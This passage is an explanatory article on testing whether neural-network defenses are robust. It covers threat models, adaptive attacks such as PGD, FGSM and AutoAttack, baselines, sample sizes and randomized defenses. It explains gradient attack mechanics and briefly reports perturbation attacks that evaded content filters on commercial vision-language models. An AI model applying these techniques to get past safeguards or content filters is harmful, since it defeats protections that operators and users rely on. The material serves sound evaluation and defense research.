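# Testing whether a defended neural network's robustness holds against adaptive attackers and accidental out-of-distribution inputs

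## Attacks, accidents and what a robustness gain means

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to cause an error. Research on it in neural networks took off in 2013, when groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy showed that a change almost invisible to a person could make an image classifier give a different label. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, security researcher Nicholas Carlini uses the stock example of a network that labels a photograph of a tabby cat correctly with 88% confidence and a nearly identical copy as "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

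Researchers have since proposed many defenses. A defense is any change to a network's architecture, training or inference that is meant to make it more robust. It yields a robustness gain if the network makes fewer errors with it than without it. Those errors can be on inputs that an attacker has prepared or on inputs that are merely unusual, such as a photograph taken in fog or an oddly worded question. The two kinds of input call for different tests, and a network can do well in one test and badly in the other.

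### Classifiers, adversarial examples and budgets

A classifier *f* assigns an input *x*, such as a list of pixel values, one label from a fixed set. The network computes a score for each label, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier returns the most probable label. The loss *L* measures how wrong the output is when the correct label is *y*. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to *y*, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, using the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Most attacks keep the weights fixed and use the gradient to adjust the input so that the loss rises.

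An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that the network gets it wrong. The limits come from the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. A white-box attacker has full access to the weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has access only to the outputs.

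A threat model usually limits the size of δ, the difference between the altered input and the original. The ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") norm of δ is the largest absolute change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the threat model allows. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. A common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

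Norm limits restrict the distance between the original and altered images, which is only a stand-in for whether they still show the same picture. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that these limits match real attackers poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

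Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after an attack. Any single attack gives only an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or attacked tasks on which the attacker gets the intended result. The per-attempt and per-task rates can differ a lot when the attacker has several tries at each task.

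### Two quantities with one name

Let *D* be the distribution of ordinary inputs, the one that the test set represents. The worst-case error at budget ε is the probability that some allowed change to an input causes an error:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\epsilon)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\text{some } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon \text{ has } f(x')\neq y\,\big]$$

The average-case error needs a second distribution, *D′*, for the inputs that the network meets in use. A difference between *D′* and the data used in training is a distribution shift, and an input unlike the training data is an out-of-distribution input. The quantity is then the plain error rate on the shifted data:

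$$R_{\text{avg}}(D')=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[\,f(x)\neq y\,\big]$$

The worst-case formula puts "some *x′*" inside the probability, so the attacker can choose a different change for each input. Carlini and colleagues put their maximum in the same place, as does *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022). *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) puts the minimum outside the probability. Taken literally, this means the attacker must find one change that works for all images at once, which is far harder.

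The average case is easy to estimate by drawing a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and counting the errors. The worst case is usually intractable to compute exactly. If an attacker can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255, each value has up to 17 permitted settings, which gives about 17 to the power 3,072 candidate images. An attack searches that space with a heuristic, which can miss images that the network misclassifies.

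Both quantities are called "robustness", partly out of habit. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech researchers have mostly used the word for the average case, such as performance under street noise, wind or background chatter. In image research, adversarial examples became so popular that many papers used "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness. The distinction dates back to at least 2015, when *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* treated robustness to adversarial changes and robustness to random noise as separate properties.

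The shared name also has a better justification. Carlini argues in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that if an adversary trying to cause a failure cannot do so, randomness alone will not either. In the notation above, if *D′* consists of inputs from *D* with label-preserving changes no larger than ε, then the average-case error cannot exceed the worst-case error. Worst-case analysis is therefore useful even where no attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas a directed search might find one.

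But the argument applies only to accidents that stay within the budget. Fog or a cheap camera can change most of an image by much more than eight brightness steps, and then neither quantity bounds the other. The argument also requires the true worst-case error, which a failed attack does not establish.

### Chosen signs and random signs

A linear model from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how much the two cases can differ. Suppose the classifier computes a weighted sum of *n* = 3,072 input values and picks a label according to whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Let every weight have size *m* = 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let the budget be ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 in the ℓ∞ norm.

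An attacker who knows the weights raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. Each of the 3,072 changes then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

$$\epsilon\, m\, n = 0.0314 \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96.$$

Now let a coin decide each sign. Each change still moves the score by 0.000314, but up or down with equal chance, so the average shift is zero. The variances add, and one standard deviation of the total is

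$$\epsilon\, m\, \sqrt{n} = 0.0314 \times 0.01 \times 55.4 \approx 0.017.$$

The ratio is √3072, or about 55. Both changes move every value by 8/255 and have a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so they are the same size in either norm and differ only in their signs.

Suppose the original image clears the threshold by 0.1. An attacker can erase that margin by changing each value by one brightness step, an eighth of the budget. Changing each value by the full budget in a random direction would erase it only if the combined effect were almost six standard deviations from the mean, which happens a few times in a billion. A tester who tried a million random patterns on this image would have less than a 0.5% chance of seeing an error, and might well call the model stable. Passing a random-noise test is therefore very weak evidence about what an attacker can do.

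Real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found marked non-linearity close to ordinary inputs, and more of it in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The sum above therefore illustrates why deep networks fail but does not fully explain it, although *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear account of adversarial examples as the generally accepted one.

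Measurements on real networks do show a gap between chosen and random changes. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and used gradients to attack each image. About 90% of test images had an adversarial example. For each of those images, they then drew 2,000 random changes, up to twice the Euclidean length of the smallest successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 caused an error in only 0.17% of the vulnerable images. That share rose to 2.6% for random changes up to five times the length of the attack, and to 41% for changes up to ten times the length. All these percentages are medians over the class pairs.

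Training with random noise also gives little protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a one-step attack that shifts each pixel by a fixed amount ε according to the sign of the loss gradient. The network's error rate under this attack was 89.4%. Training with random ±ε noise on each pixel lowered it only to 86.2%, while training on examples made by the attack lowered it to 17.9%. The 17.9% figure applies only to this one rather weak attack.

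### Changing the architecture

Adversarial training, as in that last experiment, changes the data that a network learns from. A modified architecture changes how the network computes its answer. Three examples give the flavor:

- Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combine label predictions from a network's internal layers, so that an attacker must mislead many layers at once.
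- Several of the defenses that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined apply a random transformation to each input before the network classifies it.
- k-Winners-Take-All, one of the cases in Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, uses sparse activations: it keeps the *k* largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero.

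A claim about attackers can easily lead to a claim about accidents, as in *More on Adversary Resistant Neural Networks* by the programmer Bram Cohen. He proposes a network that splits its inputs into six groups, processes every pair of groups in a separate small network, and recombines the pairs along 15 routes. This is meant to prevent any small change to the input from moving all the routes together. Cohen expects only a modest gain against true adversaries, but suggests that the network might "hallucinate" a lot less on data that is adversarial by accident. He reports no experiment for either claim, and each would need its own test.

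### Hallucination on inputs that mislead by chance

Cohen's accidental data can be called chance-adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that nobody chose in order to cause an error but that mislead the network as an attack would. "Hallucinate" is a looser term here, because it usually describes a language model giving a false or unsupported statement as if it were true, and Cohen's design is a generic network with one output value. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of a model's errors. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that the term now means different things in different contexts, and proposes inaccurate modeling of the world, visible in the output, as the common core.

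A hallucination on a chance-adversarial input occurs when a user innocently types a wording that triggers a false answer, although another wording of the same question would have got a correct one. *SECA* (2025) describes an optimizer that found wordings that keep a question's meaning, read naturally and still make a model hallucinate. It limits the distance in meaning from the original question, as a pixel budget limits the change to an image. How often users type such wordings by chance has to be measured separately, and the factor of 55 in the linear example is a good reason not to guess that rate from an attack's success.

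The same input can sometimes be either an attack or an accident. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a fabricated claim in a prompt can trigger a hallucination whether the user included it deliberately or by mistake.

Many hallucinations involve no misleading input. In one example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an open-source model was asked for a date and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The model should have abstained, either by refusing to answer or by saying "I don't know". Resistance to small misleading changes probably would not have helped, because the question was clear and the model lacked the fact.

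### How adaptive testing became the norm

Early defense papers mostly relied on static attacks, fixed in advance without regard to the defense under test. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the defense, and the case for requiring such attacks rests on the many defenses that failed against them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, from seven papers, and evaded them all. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, meaning that the network's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist nearby, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one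 partly. The share of defenses whose evaluations included adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues fitted attacks to thirteen more defenses and broke them all, although almost all had been published with adaptive tests.

These counts are not a failure rate for defenses in general. Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen to illustrate different ideas, and they allow that some of the underlying techniques may have merit. The two ICLR defenses that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and they kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack, the second at a smaller perturbation budget. But the counts do make a defense's own published score weaker evidence of robustness. Old attacks also still work. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues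 (2026) used image perturbation methods known for about a decade against six commercial vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or evade content filters, they measured success rates between 22% and 100%.

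## Fixing the claim, the baseline and the sample size before testing

The claim "this architecture is more robust" is too vague for any experiment to contradict, because it doesn't specify what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change or which network the new one is supposed to beat. Carlini and colleagues collected the accepted advice on specifying these details. They justify it on the grounds that claims should be falsifiable, and that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Researchers should settle these terms before running the first attack, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the ones under which the defense did well.

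### Writing a claim that a test can refute

The threat model has to specify the attacker's goal. The usual choice is any wrong label, because a network that resists attacks with this goal also resists attacks that aim for one particular wrong label. Some applications have a narrower concern, such as a malware filter, whose owner worries much more about malicious programs being labeled harmless than about the reverse.

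Athalye and colleagues offer a model claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255), against an attacker with full white-box access. That covers the metric, the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge. A claim about a *gain* also needs a comparison and a condition for failure. For a modified CIFAR-10 classifier it might read:

> The modified network's robust accuracy is at least 3 percentage points higher than the unmodified network's against a white-box attacker who wants any wrong label and may change each input value by up to 8/255. Its clean accuracy is at most 1 point lower. The claim fails if attacks within these limits shrink the robust accuracy gap below 3 points.

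Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. The example rightly does not name an attack. "Robust to 100 steps of gradient descent" is a poor claim because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Critics also have to stay within the limits a defense states. If a defense claims robustness to changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 does not necessarily refute it. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5, well above the claimed 1.5. Such an example may still show that the defense has little practical use.

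### What the attacker may know

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Modern cryptography follows this principle by making the algorithm public and keeping only the key secret. For a neural network, the attacker is likewise assumed to know the architecture, the training method and any preprocessing. In a white-box test, the attacker also knows the weights.

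Keeping the design secret should not count toward a defense's robustness, because designs leak and a new architecture is hard to replace. An attack by someone unaware of the defense mostly measures that person's ignorance. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 tests of detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. Carlini and colleagues later asked researchers to stop citing that work to justify testing against unaware attackers.

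A defense may keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction qualify, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

### The same network without the change

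The baseline for a modified architecture is the same network without the modification. It should have the same training data, training method, training compute, compute per prediction and amount of tuning. Any difference in these could also explain the gain.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to this standard in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. Their module, A3, rescales the activations in a late layer of an image classifier. They used adversarial training on ResNet-18, a common image network, with and without A3. The module increases the number of weights by about 2.4% and the arithmetic per prediction by about 0.4%, so size alone is unlikely to explain any gain. They also ran ablations, removing parts of the method one at a time. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD-20 is a gradient attack with 20 steps,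 and AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks.

| ResNet-18 with adversarial training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no module | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| Full method | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |
| Module switched off after training | 85.11 | 51.56 | 46.72 |
| Trained without the ranking loss | 83.49 | 51.41 | 45.41 |
| Trained without the contrastive loss | 83.57 | 58.02 | 46.70 |

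The two losses are extra training objectives that use the module. Under AutoAttack, the full method gains 3.00 points over the baseline, and 2.44 of those remain when the module is turned off at inference. Most of the gain therefore comes from how the module changed training, and only 0.56 points come from the rescaling at inference. The evidence that the training method helps is stronger than the evidence that the architecture does.

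PGD-20 alone would have suggested otherwise, since the rescaling gains 7.10 points under that attack. Each robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so the difference between two of them does not bound the true gain. An attack that works better on one network than the other can produce an apparent gain even when the two are equally robust. Another module in the same comparison, CAS, beats the baseline by 0.90 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 0.88 under AutoAttack.

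Tuning was less even, because Gonçalves and colleagues searched for good settings of A3 on this same network and dataset but ran the rival modules at their recommended settings. Accuracy under AutoAttack also depends on which of the network's four blocks the module follows, ranging from 44.75% to 47.28%. If a designer uses the test images to pick the best of the four positions, some of the measured gain comes from the selection itself. Choosing the position on separate validation images avoids this.

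Carlini and colleagues recommend a further ablation in which the tester removes every defensive component, keeps any changes unrelated to security, and attacks the resulting network. Designers often make such changes, for example to repair a side effect of the defense. If the network still looks robust without its defensive components, the remaining changes are probably interfering with the attack.

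Compute per prediction matters most for defenses that run a network many times. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested defenses that "purify" an image through a long series of random steps before classifying it. One defense's clean accuracy rose from 72% to 86% when it averaged 50 purified copies instead of using one, with no change to its design. A baseline that runs only once would lose to such a defense partly because it uses less compute.

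### Gains with other causes

Lower clean accuracy can make a network look more robust if the metric is the attack success rate among images that the network first classified correctly. Suppose a baseline classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly and 45 of those survive an attack, so the attack success rate is 50%. A modified network classifies only 70 correctly and 42 survive, so the attack success rate drops to 40% even though fewer images survive. Measuring robust accuracy over all 100 images avoids this error, since it falls from 45% to 42%.

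Networks that can reject inputs need similar care, because one that rejects everything never gives a wrong label. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting how much clean accuracy the network loses as the rejection threshold changes.

Extra training data is another common cause. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a leaderboard for comparing defenses, fixes the budget for each dataset and norm and lists clean accuracy next to robust accuracy. It also flags entries that used extra data, because this gives a clear advantage on both measures. An architecture trained with extra data needs a baseline that was also trained with it.

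When a defense combines adversarial training with a new component, it is easy to credit one with robustness that comes from the other. Many designers report that such a combination beats either part alone, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were *less* robust than adversarial training by itself. The relevant comparison is therefore with an adversarially trained network that lacks the component. Their attacks also reduced the accuracy of most of the thirteen defenses they studied to that of a baseline model.

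The baseline for an earlier defense should be its robustness under the strongest attack anyone has run on it. If a defense was reported to have 99% robustness and a later attack cut that to 80%, the baseline is 80%.

### How many images the test needs

Suppose a network classifies 11 of 100 attacked images correctly. The familiar formula of plus or minus two standard errors works poorly with counts this small. Wilson's interval is better. For an observed share *p̂* of *n* images, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

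$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a measured robust accuracy of 11 in 100, the interval is about 6% to 19%. For 110 in 1,000, it narrows to about 9% to 13%. The interval assumes that the tester drew the images at random, rather than keeping ones that had fooled some other network. It accounts only for chance variation in which images were drawn, so the true robust accuracy can lie below the whole interval if a better attack exists.

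An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a nonzero success rate. An attack with success rate *q* fails in all of *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Zero successes in 200 trials are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5%. The trials have to be independent, so 200 restarts on one image can't replace trials on 200 different images.

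A comparison of two networks should use the same images for both and look at where they disagree. Let *b* be the number of images that only the modified network gets right under attack, and *c* the number that only the baseline gets right. If neither network were better, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss, and *b* − *c* would have a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*). McNemar's test uses the ratio

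$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be luck. Take a gain of 30 images in 1,000:

| Only modified network right | Only baseline right | Disagreements | Gain | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 170 | 370 | 30 | 1.6 |

Both rows show the same 3-point gain, but only the first is clear evidence. A tester can also use the calculation to choose a sample size. An approximately 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain requires roughly 800 images if the networks disagree on 9% of them, and roughly 3,200 if they disagree on 37%. A pilot run on a few hundred images gives a rough estimate of the disagreement rate.

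CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so A3's full 3.00-point gain under AutoAttack would be 300 images, which is statistically significant however often the two networks disagree. The 0.56 points from the rescaling would be 56 images, which is significant only if switching the module on changes the outcome for fewer than about 800 images. Neither calculation accounts for the variation in robust accuracy between copies of one architecture trained from different random starting weights. The tester has to train several copies of each network to separate that variation from the effect of a design.

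### Scoring a randomized defense

Some defenses draw random numbers for every prediction, so the same attacked image may get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next. Robust accuracy then no longer has a single definition, which is one reason Croce and colleagues keep randomized models off their leaderboard.

Let *p* be the probability that the defense labels a particular attacked image correctly on one run. If the attacker gets one try, the natural score is the average of *p* over all images. If the attacker can resubmit the image *N* times and needs to win only once, the defense survives with probability *p*ᴺ. With *p* = 0.95, it survives 20 tries only 36% of the time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this effect the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They measured it on randomized smoothing, a defense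 that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Accuracy fell with repeated tries even at 100 copies per vote, but it did not fall when the defense reused the same noise every time.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) proposes a third score, for which the defender averages the network's outputs over many runs and uses the top label of the average. This makes the classifier effectively deterministic. The score is fair if the deployed system also averages its outputs, but not if it answers after a single run, because the averaged classifier is then not the one deployed.

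Evaluators should state in the claim which of these applies, which depends on how much a failed attempt harms the attacker. Someone probing an online filter or a language model can often retry with almost no penalty, but a person trying to fool a camera at a border gate probably can't.

Single runs are also noisy. Du and colleagues tested a purification defense three times on the same 60 images and measured robust accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58% with one run per image, and 55%, 57% and 58% with 50 runs per image. More runs do not make up for too few images. An accuracy of 57% on 60 images still has a 95% interval of about 44% to 68%.

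A common mistake is to stop an attack at the first misclassification, which may be due to chance. If an attack takes 100 steps and checks the label after each, an image that keeps a probability *p* = 0.95 of being classified correctly will almost certainly be misclassified at least once, although the attack has achieved very little. One purification defense had a published robust accuracy of 47% against DiffAttack, an earlier attack. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack and re-scored its saved images with 50 fresh runs each, the figure was 62%. Their own attack, scored the same way, reduced robust accuracy to 43%.

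Chance errors can also make a randomized defense look more robust than it is. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traces a fault in AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses to how it chooses between the original image and the attacked ones. Presumably, the attack can select a weak candidate because the model misclassified it by chance, and that candidate then fails to fool the model on the next run. Evaluating the candidates 20 times and keeping the one with the lowest accuracy reduced measured robust accuracy by up to 10 points.

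A tester can ablate a defense's randomness by using the same random numbers for every prediction. Lucas and colleagues did this to DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. Robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when the defense alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with one. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise removal. But the drop from 88% to 67% could mean either that fresh noise protects the network or that it only hampers the attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the second could happen. An attack that averages gradients over many random draws optimizes its change to the image for the average network, but the prediction then uses a single new draw, for which that change is not the best one.

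## Running the standard attacks

Once the claim and the baseline are fixed, testing starts with attacks that have public code. These take little effort to run and are enough to expose many weak defenses. Most are based on projected gradient descent (PGD), the method used for the A3 module's PGD-20 figures.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD alters an image in small steps. Each step moves in a direction that should raise the loss, and a correction follows whenever the image leaves the budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, credit the attack to groups led by Alexey Kurakin and Aleksander Madry. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

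$$x^{(k+1)}=P\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

where η is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry of the gradient, so every input value moves by exactly η. The projection *P* takes any value that has strayed more than ε from the original and resets it to the nearest permitted value. It also keeps every value between black and full brightness. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer.

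Take an input with only two values. Let *u* and *v* be the changes to them, in units that make the ℓ∞ budget equal to 1. Suppose the wrong label wins once *J* = 2*u* + *v* − 3*uv* exceeds 2.5, and let the attack use *J* as its loss. The gradient is (2 − 3*v*, 1 − 3*u*). With a step size of 0.5, the attack starts at the original input and goes as follows:

| Step | Position (*u*, *v*) | *J* | Gradient | Next position |
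|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, −2) | (1.5, −0.5), projected to (1, −0.5) |

At (1, −0.5), *J* is 3, so the label changes. The attack first raised *v* and then had to lower it, because the effect of *v* on the loss reverses once *u* passes one third.

The step size matters a great deal even here. With a step of 1, the attack jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where *J* is again 0 and the gradient points straight back, so the attack bounces between the two points forever. With a step of 0.01, the attack only reaches (0.2, 0.2) after 20 steps. In both cases, a tester would record the input as robust.

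The starting point matters too. An attack that starts at (−0.8, 0.9) moves to the corner (−1, 1) and stays there because the gradient keeps pushing it outward. *J* is 2 in that corner, just short of an error. Testers usually address this with random restarts, running PGD from several random points within the budget and counting the input as misclassified if any run finds an error.

### The one-step ancestor

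The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step as large as the whole budget:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

FGSM is the best possible attack on a linear classifier, and it shifted the score by 0.96 in the linear example. In the two-value example, it reaches (1, 1) and fails, even though an adversarial example exists. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original input, so it can fail when the loss curves within the budget, even if the network is no more robust. It's fine as a quick check that the attack code works, but high accuracy under FGSM doesn't support any claim about robustness.

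### Why the choice of loss matters

PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, which can leave it with no direction to follow. Let *z* be the network's scores, called logits, before softmax turns them into probabilities *p*. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x\big(z_i-z_y\big)$$

The sum runs over the wrong labels. If the network is almost certain of the correct label, every *p*<sub>i</sub> in the sum is close to zero, and so is the gradient. If the correct label's score is 110 points above the next label's, the next label has a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁸. This is below the smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold, so the computer rounds it to zero.

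A designer can cause this by accident. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1, but it doesn't change the network's decisions, so its true robustness stays the same. Croce and Hein found that almost all gradient entries were zero in a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019). Dividing its logits by a constant before running the same PGD attack gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

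Margin-based losses skip the softmax. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it turns positive exactly when the label changes. It still grows and shrinks with the logits, and an extreme scale could in principle upset it too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

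$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

With logits of 10, 7 and 2, and the first label correct, the CW loss is −3 and the DLR loss is −3/8. If every logit is 1,000 times larger, the CW loss is −3,000 and the DLR loss is still −3/8. (A classifier with only two labels has no third logit, so a tester needs another loss there.)

The loss matters more than the step rule. Across 43 networks, the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy. Switching the loss to DLR lowered that by 4.4 points, switching to an automatic step size lowered it by 0.8, and doing both lowered it by 6.3.

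### AutoAttack

That automatic version is Auto-PGD, or APGD. Its initial step size is twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. It then checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22 and 41 and then at shorter intervals. APGD halves the step size if the loss rose in fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check, or if the step size stayed the same at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. In the two-value example, halving the step size from 1 to 0.5 is enough to stop the bouncing. The tester chooses only the number of steps, so they can't weaken the attack, deliberately or not, by choosing a poor step size.

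AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two older attacks:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** runs once for 100 steps and accepts any wrong label.
- **APGD with a targeted DLR loss** aims in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 that is all of them.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. The attack succeeds if that change fits the budget. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, and works on some networks whose gradients mislead PGD.
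- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help according to the network's output scores, and stops after 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Robust accuracy measured this way can be much lower than under any single attack, since two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images. To save time, the software runs the attacks in sequence and tries each one only on the images that no earlier attack has broken.

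The table gives percent accuracy for four CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, at budgets of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry's adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
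| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the first network, the three gradient attacks gave similar results. On the second, cross-entropy alone would have made the network look almost immune. FAB failed completely on k-Winners-Take-All, the sparse-activation defense, while Square Attack did better than any attack that used gradients. An attack without gradients should not beat attacks with full access to the network, so a result like this strongly suggests that the gradients are unreliable.

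Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of PGD with 200 steps each. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense, but don't claim it is definitive.

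### Adversarial training as the reference defense

The first network in that table comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Madry and colleagues, and is the usual reference point for other defenses. Their method trains on attacked images, which PGD generates afresh as the weights change:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

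The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss under it. This is the same idea as Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, but with a much stronger attack than FGSM.

AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. As of April 2026, RobustBench still lists 44.04% as the best known figure for that network. Very few defenses from that period have held up as well, which makes adversarial training a hard baseline to beat.

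### The RobustBench leaderboard

Croce and colleagues rank image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which they run themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. On CIFAR-10 and the similar but finer-grained CIFAR-100, the attack can change each image by at most 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. Separate rankings cover common corruptions such as noise and blur, which involve no attacker.

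A network has to meet three conditions to enter:

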